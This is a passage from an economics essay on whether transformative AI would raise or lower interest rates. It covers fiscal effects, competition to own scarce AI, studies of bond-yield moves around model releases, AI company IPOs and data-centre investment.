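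Yields can fall only so far, because a bond never pays more than it promises. Once investors are sure of being repaid, further surpluses go to taxpayers. Kung and his coauthors estimate that an extra percentage point of growth would raise the value of the debt by 108%. Bondholders could collect a gain that large only if consumer prices fell sharply, so that the fixed payments bought much more, or if yields became deeply negative. Their estimate for an extra tenth of a point is more believable, but it still depends on an unspecified improvement in the government's finances after 2055, because the surpluses they project before then have a negative combined value.

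Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also find that faster growth would help reduce federal debt. If private business productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster, debt after three decades would be 39 percentage points of GDP below the projected 175%. But higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. Thirty come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, which means retirees would fall behind workers, and schools, roads and defence would shrink relative to the economy.

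Voters may not put up with that. Dynan and her coauthors note that federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and neither has most spending outside pensions and health care. They conclude that the improvement could be partly illusory. Kung and his coauthors make a similar point about taxes. Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years through the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. The fiscal argument therefore depends on politicians saving a windfall, which they seldom do.

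AI could also shrink the tax base. The elasticity of 1.07 comes from an economy in which workers receive most of the income and pay tax on it. Dynan and her coauthors include a scenario with 6% fewer workers, in which all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The effect on tax revenue depends on how lightly the government taxes those owners.

Suppose a government takes 25% of wages and 10% of capital income. With a labour share of 60%, it collects 19% of GDP. In the extreme scenario for 2030 that Korinek and colleagues describe, the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, but the labour share is 45%. Revenue would then be about 18% higher, so the elasticity of revenue with respect to GDP would be roughly 0.5. If wages vanished, the economy would have to be nearly twice its present size to bring in the same revenue, and the government would have many more people to support.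 A higher tax on capital would solve this, but it would lower yields now only if investors expected it.

### If growth reached 30%

*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the bond fund manager PIMCO, argues that AI could lower neutral rates over the medium term through precautionary saving and better government finances, even if it raises growth in the long run. This is plausible for modest growth. But in the example from Chow and colleagues, growth of 30% raises the real rate by 28 percentage points, to 31%, and the forces that lower rates would have to offset that whole increase.

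Safer government debt could not keep yields from rising if growth reached 30%. The economy would double in less than three years, so the government could easily repay its current debt, provided it taxed whoever received the income. But people expecting to be that much richer would want 31% even from a borrower who was certain to repay. Greater safety can only remove the part of the yield that compensates lenders for default, inflation and similar risks. The American thirty-year real yield was 2.75% in March 2026, so that part can't be anywhere near the 28 percentage points needed to offset the rise.

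The capital owners in Caballero's model wouldn't lower the safe rate either, at least while the growth lasted. Their saving reduces the return on capital only after AI has spread as far as it can and extra machines become less useful. An economy still growing at 30% hasn't reached that point. Its owners can put all their savings into machines that keep earning a high return, so they have no reason to lend safely at 2% or 3%. The rate could fall a long way after growth had made them very rich and then slowed.

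Displaced workers' saving could still hold the rate down, but only under demanding conditions. If the workers in the earlier table still averaged 2% growth while the economy grew by 30%, the owners' spending would have to grow by 58% on average. The owners would want to borrow at a zero rate unless they faced equal chances each year of multiplying their spending by about 2.5 or cutting it by nearly 40%. Such risk is conceivable while nobody knows which companies will win or whether the owners will keep what they have, but it is hard to believe in an economy that has grown by 30% for several years running. Limits on borrowing would also be hard to maintain, since the owners could offer many profitable machines as security.

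The workers would also have to stay poor. Suppose their share of output drops from 60% to 5%, all of it from government payments. Their spending falls to a twelfth of what it was, then grows with the economy. At 11% growth, the rate in Maresca's 2026 paper, their spending takes about twenty-four years to recover, so even a bond that pays in twenty years is valuable to them. At 30% growth, it recovers in less than ten. They would badly want bonds that paid out in the first few years, and might accept a negative yield on them. But they would pay almost nothing for a bond that paid out thirty years after their wages stopped, because by then they would be spending about two hundred times as much as they did when they worked.

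## Whether wealth held today buys a share of future AI

Interest rates rise in Maresca's 2025 model, where every household can buy a share of future AI, and fall in the 2026 model, where many people can't. Which model applies to the couple depends first on what kind of wealth would give them a share.

### If bonds counted as well as capital

The 2025 sharing rule counts a household's capital and ignores its bonds. Suppose instead that a dollar of bonds counts for a fraction φ (phi) of a dollar of capital:

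units of AI labour received = ((own capital + φ × own bonds) ÷ average capital)^λ

The rule is Maresca's at φ = 0 and counts net wealth at φ = 1. The average in the denominator stays the same because one household's loan is another's debt, so bonds add up to zero.

An extra dollar of capital still raises an average household's AI labour by λ ÷ k. An extra dollar of bonds now raises it by φ times as much, so a premium appears in both Euler equations:

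capital: u′(c now) = β × expected [(1 + r_k) × u′(c next year)] + p × (λ ÷ k) × V

bonds: u′(c now) = β × (1 + r_b) × expected u′(c next year) + φ × p × (λ ÷ k) × V

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal. If households know the rental rate a year ahead, this simplifies to

bond rate − rental rate = (1 − φ) × strategic premium

where the strategic premium is p × (λ ÷ k) × V, divided by β × expected u′(c next year) to turn it into a rate of return. At φ = 1 the gap disappears.

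The equation for capital doesn't contain φ, the weight bonds get relative to capital, and no household in the model ends up holding any bonds. Changing φ therefore changes the bond rate but not how much households save, spend or build. With Cotra's forecasts and λ = 1, the one-year bond rate is 9.85% if bonds don't count, about 6.2% if they count half as much as capital, and 2.6% if they count fully. The model's parameters put the rental rate at about 2.6% too, so the bond rate could be that low even with households saving 80% of output.

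If bonds counted toward a household's share of future AI, the bond rate would keep falling. If households went on saving 80% and AI didn't arrive, the rental rate would drop to about 1.3% after ten years, and the bond rate would drop with it. The steep rise in interest rates therefore depends on bonds not counting toward that share.

Maresca doesn't specify how wealth turns into a share of AI, and says it could happen through markets or politics. If rich people get their share by influencing governments, wealth held in bonds should work as well as wealth held in factories, and φ is close to 1.

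If people buy their share on the day AI arrives, it matters how long their bonds have left to run. A one-year loan about to be repaid is nearly as good as cash, but a bond with twenty years left is nearly useless because the interest rate in the model rises toward about 31% once AI arrives. At a yield of 3%, a promise of $1 in twenty years costs 55 cents, and at 31% it costs less than half a cent. In this case the contest would raise long yields but leave the one-year rate close to the rental rate, so the paper's most striking result, a jump in the one-year rate from 3% to about 10%, would not happen.

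Maresca's rule makes more sense if the price of AI shares jumps before anyone can sell their bonds. Suppose shares in AI companies become five times as expensive overnight. Someone who had lent $10,000 could then buy only a fifth of the stake it would have bought the day before, so φ would be about 0.2. But an investor who owned $10,000 of tractors would have the same problem. The rule treats all capital alike, whereas in this case only AI shares would preserve an investor's stake. Investors who saw the jump coming would already have bid up the price of those shares.

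### Whether AI labour stays scarce

Households in the model compete for AI labour because its total supply is fixed. Maresca fixed it to separate the effect of redistribution from the effect of growth. He accepts that treating AI labour as something people can build, like other capital, might better describe how AI spreads, but leaves that for later research.

Critics object that the main results depend on this choice, since companies can build AI to meet demand. Maresca has replied that building and racing are probably both happening, and that the paper is about the race. As evidence of a race, Maresca cited Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who expects companies to build too much because "everybody's going to race". That is good evidence that companies compete, but it fits poorly with a model in which the prize is fixed, because a race that ends in too many data centres makes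 AI labour abundant.

The size of the premium depends on how long the scarcity lasts. In the earlier example, all future pay from one unit of AI labour was worth $9.5 million to a household with $950,000 of capital, and a 1% chance of arrival produced a premium of 10 percentage points. Now suppose anyone can eventually build a unit for $50,000. Once they can, competition pushes a unit's pay down until it just covers the cost of the machine. A household that received a unit at the start would gain only the pay from the scarce years. If there were no scarce years, it would save only the $50,000 needed to build a unit. The next table keeps the example's other assumptions, including η = 1 and λ = 1, and shows the premium before households respond by saving more.

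| How long AI labour stays scarce | Value of one unit to the household | Strategic premium |
|---|---|---|
| For ever | $9.5 million | 10 points |
| Ten years | $0.9 million | 1 point |
| Five years | $0.5 million | 0.5 points |
| Not at all | $50,000 | 0.05 points |

Even ten years of scarcity removes nine-tenths of the premium. Expected growth could still raise interest rates, as Chow and colleagues argue, but the competition to own future AI would add little to the increase.

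So the contest matters only if something stays scarce for a long time. AI software is unlikely to stay scarce, because anyone with the files can copy it almost instantly onto available hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore predicts that computing hardware and robots will be the bottleneck, and that their owners' share of income will rise towards 100%. Firms can make more of both, but a chip factory takes years to build, so the rows for five and ten years seem to fit this case better than the first row does.

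Land is scarcer, because nobody can build more of it. Trammell and Patel think it might eventually become much more valuable if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. For now, the price of a median American house is enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so buyers don't seem to be paying much for that possibility. Land is also one of the few scarce assets an ordinary family could buy today.

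Patents and trade secrets could keep AI scarce even though copying it costs almost nothing. A company with the only model good enough to replace accountants could charge far more than the model costs to run. *Redistributive Policies* predicts that a few firms will dominate because training a leading model is expensive and the finished software can spread quickly. It also suggests that these firms are keeping prices low for now to grow. If so, the profits from AI would go mostly to a handful of companies, and savers would have to own those companies in particular to get a share.

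### Whether ordinary savers can buy in

Ordinary savers may not be able to buy shares in those companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders can't easily tell what a secret technology is worth, and explaining it to them makes it less valuable. Because large investors can send experts to examine it in confidence and small investors can't, small investors will pay less for the shares, which gives the company a reason to stay private.

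This matters because young firms often grow fastest before they go public. The gains from that period go to founders, early employees and private investors. Ordinary savers get some of them indirectly, because anyone who owns Microsoft shares owns a little of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and banks lend their customers' deposits to private firms. Trammell and Patel also think AI could reverse the trend by making secret technology easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

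They expect the reverse if wealth becomes extremely concentrated, because listing is expensive and few companies would list to reach "everyone else's nickels". So far, though, the leading AI companies have needed that money. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which presented itself to investors as an AI business, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

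The public bought only a small piece of Anthropic. The $81.3 billion of shares sold in the IPO amounted to about 5.4% of the company, based on the $1.5 trillion valuation in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the offer for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), and they received about 15%, according to a Chinese financial news report (Yicai, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026). That is roughly $12 billion of shares, or 0.8% of the company.

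Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares from existing shareholders, but at the market price. The shares cost $83 in the offer, opened at $111.50 and were at about $95 by early afternoon. By then, $10,000 invested at the offer price was worth about $11,400, while $10,000 invested at the opening price was worth about $8,500.

The buyers also got little control. The public shares have capped votes, and a trust picks the board (Thoelcke 2026, *What You'll Actually Own If You Buy Into the Anthropic IPO*). Capped votes don't reduce a shareholder's part of any dividend, but they leave small shareholders with little say over whether the company pays one.

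OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, but said that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

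These listings weaken the argument that ordinary savers can't own shares in leading AI companies, but they don't help people with no savings. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022, directly or through funds. The companies that matter most when transformative AI arrives may also be ones that are private today or don't exist yet.

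Unequal access to financial returns could matter even among people who save equally. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2024) models an economy that automates more and more tasks while people make ordinary decisions about saving and work. In the model, unequal access to these returns divides people into capitalists and workers.

Access to higher-return investments can make a large difference to savers. For example, two sisters earn the same wage and each save $20,000 a year for twenty years. One can invest only at 3% and ends up with about $540,000, which brings in $16,000 a year. The other can invest at 10% and ends up with about $1.15 million, which brings in $115,000 a year. If both then lose their jobs to AI, only the second sister can live on the income from her capital.

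In Maresca's formula, a large λ has a similar effect, because a household's share of AI then rises more than proportionally with its wealth. Maresca notes that this makes competition fiercer among the rich and lowers the stakes for everyone else. If a household with half the average capital adds 1% to it, the household gains 0.005 units of AI labour at λ = 1 but only 0.0025 at λ = 4. For a household with twice the average, a 1% increase brings 0.02 units at λ = 1 and 0.64 at λ = 4.

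Poorer households would therefore have little reason to compete for a share of future AI. They would still fear losing their wages, and if they saved in safe bonds instead, they would push safe interest rates down, as in Maresca's 2026 paper. At the same time, the rich might be bidding up the price of AI companies.

### Whether the claims would hold

Even someone who owns the right shares needs other people to respect that ownership after AI arrives. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could make property more secure than it has ever been. If people used AI to make the world more stable, or to let the rich control what happens to their money after they die, wars and spendthrift heirs would no longer break up great fortunes. The heirs of whoever was richest at the start could then end up with nearly everything. People who expected that would have an even stronger reason to buy early.

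A government might instead nationalise the AI companies without paying for them. If there were a 30% chance of this, an extra dollar of capital would secure AI labour only in the other 70% of cases, and the 10-point premium in the example would fall to about 7. So some doubt about property rights reduces the premium without removing it. But a government that seized AI companies might still repay its own bonds, perhaps out of the companies' profits. Its bonds could then be safer than shares, and savers who thought this likely would accept a lower yield on them.

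Shares would also be worthless if people lost control of AI and the systems kept what they earned. If nobody survived, savings would be useless, and the prospect of this would raise interest rates as any other extinction risk does. If people survived, they would be in much the same position as the citizens of a country whose AI belongs entirely to foreigners. *Redistributive Policies* treats loss of control and foreign ownership as identical for inequality within a country, since the income goes outside the population either way. Its case for redistributing capital income assumes that AI remains aligned with human interests.

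Taxes and transfers seem a more likely limit on what owners keep. Suppose a government takes a fraction t of all AI income and divides it equally. Each household then gets

units of AI labour received = (1 − t) × (own capital ÷ average capital)^λ + t

An average household still gets the income of one unit, whatever the tax. But 1% more capital brings it only (1 − t) × λ% more AI income, so the tax has the same effect on its incentive to save as a lower λ. With λ = 1, a 50% tax cuts the premium in the example from 10 points to 5, and a 90% tax cuts it to 1 point.

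A fixed income wouldn't have the same effect. If the economy grew by 30% a year, it would be about fourteen times as large after ten years, so paying everyone $20,000 a year would take a fourteenth as much of national income as it did at the start. That would leave nearly all AI income for households to compete over. *Redistributive Policies* favours either giving everyone a stake in capital, including computers and robots, or paying a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxes on it. Both would give people without savings a share of AI that grows with the economy.

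A single country may be unable to do this. If foreigners own 80% of the AI that works there and the government can't tax their profits, households can share only a fifth of what the AI earns. Voting in their own country could then give the couple no say over most of the income that replaced their wages.

If people do trust a government to share AI income equally, Maresca's two models no longer make opposite predictions. Nobody has a reason to compete for capital, and workers who don't expect to become poor don't need to accumulate safe bonds. Expected growth is then the main remaining influence on interest rates, and it raises long-term rates much more than short-term ones.

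## What bond yields have done when AI news arrives

The theories differ on whether news of faster AI progress should raise or lower interest rates. AI companies release new models on known dates and government bonds trade all day, so economists can see whether yields rise or fall around each release.

Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, beginning with ChatGPT. In the July 2026 version of their paper, US government bond yields at some maturities fall by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) around these dates and stay lower for about six weeks. That is a large move for bonds with no direct connection to AI. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields would instead rise on news of faster growth.

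Like Chow and colleagues, Andrews and Farboodi prefer bonds to shares, whose prices also depend on the profits people expect.

### Measuring the response to a new model

Andrews and Farboodi follow yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They start early because news of a model can leak. They also try a shorter window of 15 trading days on each side.

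The windows overlap a great deal, especially in 2025, which has 16 of the 30 dates. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, three trading days after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Andrews and Farboodi treat the change in yields on 27 February as the sum of a typical "release day" effect and a typical "three days later" effect. They estimate an effect for each day in the window and add them up to get the total response. This works if all releases affect yields in much the same way, which they admit may not be true.

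Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fall around 30 release dates could be luck. As one check, Andrews and Farboodi use a permutation test. They pick random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, measure how yields moved around them, and repeat this 5,000 times. The share of rounds with a change at least as large as the real one gives the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. Economists usually want a p-value below 0.05.

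If companies rush out models in response to one another, real releases come in clusters that random dates don't reproduce well. A time-shift test avoids this problem by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that the releases line up with the wrong yields. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi left out releases after 7 July 2025.

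A new model can also disappoint, so the study separates good news from bad using the Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. A release counts as good news, meaning only news of faster progress, if the median forecast moved earlier around it. By this measure, 17 releases were good news and 13 were bad.

The table gives p-values for the fall in yields. They allow for Andrews and Farboodi having tested many bonds at once, which makes a chance result more likely.

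| | Random dates, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 good-news releases | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 bad-news releases | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The evidence comes almost entirely from the good-news releases and is stronger in the shorter window. In that window, yields also tended to fall more when a release brought forecasts forward by more, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. In the longer window the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be chance.

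### How far to trust the result

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Bank failures can push investors into government bonds, which lowers yields. With so few releases, one such coincidence could distort the average, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around good-news releases every time, though the fall was no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or trios were left out.

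They also allowed for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. In another check, they drew the random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, government bond auctions or big technology conferences. The fall in long-term yields stayed significant in both checks. It also appeared in each year from 2023 to 2025, although no year has enough releases to be strong evidence on its own.

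The timing is harder to explain, because yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public. But it is hard to see how a handful of testers could move the market for American government debt, one of the most heavily traded in the world. Andrews and Farboodi also find no unusual trading volume in the bonds around releases, and no consistent response in the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the AI companies. If these releases changed investors' view of the whole economy, they would probably change investors' view of Nvidia too.

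The windows also overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the study's 38 months contain only about 800 trading days. An average day therefore falls in more than two windows, which leaves few ordinary days for comparison. This is a good reason to put more weight on the shorter window.

Christensen and Rudebusch think that even the shorter window is too long, because it picks up other news. They measure yields only from the day before a release to the day after, since investors have every reason to react quickly. They use 26 of the releases, up to September 2025, and correct the date of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released on 11 December 2024, not at the end of January. In these narrow windows the ten-year real yield still falls, by 1.29 basis points a day, or nearly 4 per release. That is much less than in the longer windows, and with a p-value between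 0.05 and 0.10, it is only just distinguishable from chance.

The other oddity is that yields don't rise on bad news. If news of faster progress lowers them, news of slower progress should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't really bad news, just less impressive models. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones. Their explanation is plausible, but the probability rose around only three of the 13 bad-news releases and stayed flat around nine. It was already above 95% by late 2023, so it had little room to rise.

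### One result and two opposite readings

An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, July 2025), covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. It concluded that new models had led investors to expect less growth, less existential risk, or both. The paper's present title is a question about whether markets believe in transformative AI. When it came out under that title, the blog Marginal Revolution answered "No". An article about the research from the business school MIT Sloan took much the same view, though it wrongly said that bond prices had fallen, when yields fell and prices rose. Kung and his coauthors called this pessimistic interpretation the conventional one, and questioned it.

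The 2026 version concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously. This is mainly a change of interpretation, since the direction of the result is the same. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an article for a general audience, had already reported that long-term yields fell by more than ten basis points around a typical release. If investors thought AI was irrelevant to the economy, new models wouldn't move government bonds in either direction, so the earlier "No" was always too strong. But we can't tell from a fall in yields what investors do expect.

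Andrews and Farboodi quantify those expectations by applying the standard model, the rule of thumb with extinction risk included, to the real rates that investors can lock in today for loans starting in ten years. They assume AI will have begun to affect growth by then. Around an average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other times. With η = 2, the model implies that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points, their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two.

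Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower rates, but it should lower them most for the most distant loans, because a wrong guess about the growth rate matters more the longer it compounds. Andrews and Farboodi find that rates for loans ending in eleven years and in twenty years fell by about the same amount, and conclude that uncertainty played little part.

Extinction and total abundance would affect bond prices in the same way, because a repaid dollar is useless after either. But bond prices can show whether changes in the chance of such an extreme outcome explain all of the price changes around AI releases. Suppose an ordinary bond would cost 60 cents and an inflation-linked bond 80 cents if no extreme outcome were possible. A 10% chance of one cuts the prices to 54 and 72 cents, so the ordinary bond still costs three-quarters as much as the other. If only this chance had changed,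 that ratio would have stayed the same. It rose for bonds of nine years or more, so investors must also have changed their minds about the futures in which money still matters. They may have come to expect less inflation in the long run.

Taken literally, the standard model gives results that are hard to believe. If all 30 releases had the average effect and the effects added up, investors would have cut their forecast of annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, enough to turn 2% growth into 0.5%. Alternatively, they would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance) by 2.93 points. That chance must then have been at least 2.93% before ChatGPT. But the thirty-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without nearly 3 points of compensation for this risk, it would have been below −1%.

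### Which other explanations fit

Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider three ways AI could lower safe rates while raising growth: workers who fear for their wages save more, owners who get richer save more, and the government becomes better able to repay its debts. All three are consistent with the fall in yields, but they differ in how well they explain its size and the behaviour of other prices.

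Workers' saving doesn't easily explain the size of the fall in yields. By the rough calculation given earlier for Maresca's 2026 model, a 25% chance that the short-term rate drops to zero within a decade lowers the ten-year yield by about a quarter of a percentage point. To lower it by ten basis points, a release would have to raise that chance by ten percentage points, which can't happen 30 times. The problem is smaller with Christensen and Rudebusch's narrow windows, which imply a total fall of about one percentage point instead of three. Even one point is a lot for a model with a muted effect on yields, and it is twice the half-point fall in Caballero's illustration of owners who save more.

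The fiscal explanation can account for the size of the fall in yields. Kung and his coauthors estimate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would lower yields by at least 0.7 points, so a release would need to raise expected growth by only about 0.014 points. But if government debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of that. Corporate bond yields also fell around the good-news releases. If the government alone had become a safer borrower, corporate yields would have fallen less than government yields. Instead, the gap between them narrowed slightly, if it changed at all. This counts against the fiscal explanation but doesn't rule it out, because AI might have made companies safer borrowers at the same time.

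None of the explanations accounts well for every finding. The simplest possibility is that the true effect is smaller than the estimate, which is quite likely with only 30 overlapping windows.

### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all the models in the main studies are closed-weight, meaning the company keeps the trained model on its own computers and sells access to it. Other companies, such as Meta and China's DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares 24 closed releases with 23 open ones between late 2022 and August 2025.

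Fifteen trading days after a release, the thirty-year government yield had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points if the release was closed and risen by 11 to 15 if it was open. Inflation-linked yields fell by 7 to 10 basis points after closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 after open ones, so roughly half of the difference in the thirty-year yield reflected inflation. The average effect across all 47 releases was close to zero.

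Open models tend to be less advanced, and many are Chinese, so those traits, rather than the licence, might explain how yields moved. Björkegren checked this by splitting the releases by performance, by distance from the best model of the day, by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later, and by whether the open models came from China. None of these splits produced a consistent difference in yields. The forecast result is in some tension with Andrews and Farboodi's division into good and bad news, and suggests that the division may apply only to closed models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

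One possible reason for the contrast is that closed and open models benefit different people. The profits from a closed model go largely to its owner. Björkegren cites research that open models are 70% to 90% cheaper than closed models of similar ability, so the gains are spread among the firms and people who use them. If closed releases make investors expect a richer elite and poorer workers, safe rates should fall, as in the models of Maresca (2026) and Caballero. If open releases make them expect wider prosperity, rates should rise, as Chow and colleagues argue. Open models might also push rates up by leading more firms to borrow to buy their own computers. The fiscal explanation fits less well, because growth raises tax revenue whichever kind of model produces it.

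The difference between open and closed releases is weak evidence, because the rise in yields after open releases is harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall after closed ones, particularly in shorter windows. Björkegren also tried several ways of dividing the models, and the best of several results is more likely to be due to chance than the result of a single test is. Still, anyone who concludes from the closed releases that AI progress itself lowers interest rates has to explain why yields didn't fall after open ones.

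### The level of rates

Real yields have fallen around AI releases but risen considerably overall. According to Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, from January 2020 to September 2025 the ten-year real yield fell by a total of about 1 percentage point over the 75 days in their AI windows and rose by about 2.6 points over all other days combined.

They focus mainly on the neutral rate. They estimate it by starting with the real yields on long-term bonds and subtracting the extra return that lenders get for tying up their money and, in some versions, for holding bonds that are harder to sell. The result is the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years from now. Four such estimates have risen by between 0.96 and 1.47 percentage points from their lows in 2020 or 2021, but they fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in the AI windows.

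The real yield on a five-year loan starting five years from now, which covers the same years, fell by about 0.63 points in those windows. So less than half of the fall seems to come from lower expected interest rates, and the rest from a smaller reward for lending long-term. This split is rough, since the fall in that yield isn't statistically significant, but it matters for the argument because the theories of Chow and Maresca are about expected rates.

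Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in the neutral rate a puzzle. News about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of it, and estimates of the rate fell around Federal Reserve meetings. The two suggest that investors may learn about AI more gradually, from company results, rumours and seeing people use it. If so, AI could be pushing rates up on ordinary days even though rates fall when a new model comes out.

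Their data end in September 2025, and rates have risen sharply since early 2026. The ten-year real yield began 2026 at 1.94% and fell to 1.72% in late February (*10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026*, 2026). It was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). Its long-term average is 0.99% (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026). The thirty-year real yield had passed 3% by August (金融界, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率*, 2026, in Chinese) and has probably risen since.

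*Is It Real?* (Chinn, September 2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real rates. The housing economist Tom Lawler found that much of the year's rise came from higher expected short-term rates, as reported in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). The growth theory would predict this, but investors would also expect higher short-term rates if they thought the Federal Reserve would have to fight inflation. Heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies is another common explanation for the rise in yields.

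Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). The earlier calculation assumed that growth jumps to 30% for the last five years of a ten-year bond's life. If expected growth caused a fifth of this year's one-point rise in the ten-year real yield, that calculation implies that investors raised the chance of such a jump by about 3 percentage points. If expected growth caused the whole rise, they raised it by about 13 points. Rates are therefore high enough that the bond market could be taking explosive growth somewhat seriously, although the yields alone don't show that AI is the cause.

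### Why rates aren't 10%

When people compete for AI labour that is allocated in proportion to wealth, Maresca's 2025 model predicts a one-year real rate of about 10% under Cotra's forecasts and 16% under the Metaculus forecasts. The thirty-year rate is about 12% in both cases. Actual rates are much lower. In early December the two-year government yield was 4.86% before inflation. The thirty-year real yield is about a quarter of the model's 12%, and well below the 5.7% to 7.2% that the model gives for growth without competition.

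The obvious explanation is that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. For the model to fit today's rates, they would have to be almost certain that it won't arrive next year. In the earlier example, each 1% chance of arrival next year adds about 10 percentage points to the interest rate before households start to save more. That is the relevant figure because American households haven't cut their spending by anything like three-quarters. Even if a full percentage point of today's short-term rate were a strategic premium, the implied chance of arrival next year would be only one in a thousand.

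Metaculus forecasters give general AI a one in four chance of arriving by March 2028. They could be far too optimistic, and their definition of general AI is less demanding than the model's definition of transformative AI. But investors as a group would have to put the chance at less than a hundredth of that. If interest rates reflect an average of beliefs weighted by wealth, people who agree with the forecasters would have to own less than 1% of all wealth, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation.

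More plausibly, some investors expect transformative AI, but one of the model's doubtful assumptions is wrong. Bonds may be nearly as good as capital for securing a share of AI, AI labour may not stay scarce, or the premium may show up in share prices instead. For example, if the scarcity lasted only ten years, a premium of one point would fit a 1% chance of arrival next year, ten times the earlier figure.

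Extra saving by worried workers and rich owners could also be holding rates down while competition pushes them up. For this to explain the gap, each force would have to move rates by at least 7 percentage points, and the two would have to almost cancel out, leaving rates at a level economists can explain without AI. That would be a remarkable coincidence. If the balance shifted, rates could change by several points in either direction.

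## Whether the AI investment boom is a race for ownership

Even if competition to own AI and workers' precautionary saving had offsetting effects on interest rates, both would raise household saving because both make people spend less. Household saving is therefore a better test of Maresca's 2025 model than interest rates are. Most discussion of an AI race, however, is about a few technology companies and their enormous spending on data centres.

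### How large the boom is

Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

The boom's share of the economy depends on which spending is counted. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add the software company Oracle and compare the five companies' investment with US GDP. This investment was 0.6% of GDP in 2022 and was heading for 2.4% in 2026, or about 2.5% under the companies' October plans. But these figures include spending outside the United States and on things like Amazon's warehouses. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share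 of US GDP*, counts only AI-related data centres and equipment inside the country, and gets about 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5%, which is twice its usual share before the boom and similar to the peak in telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

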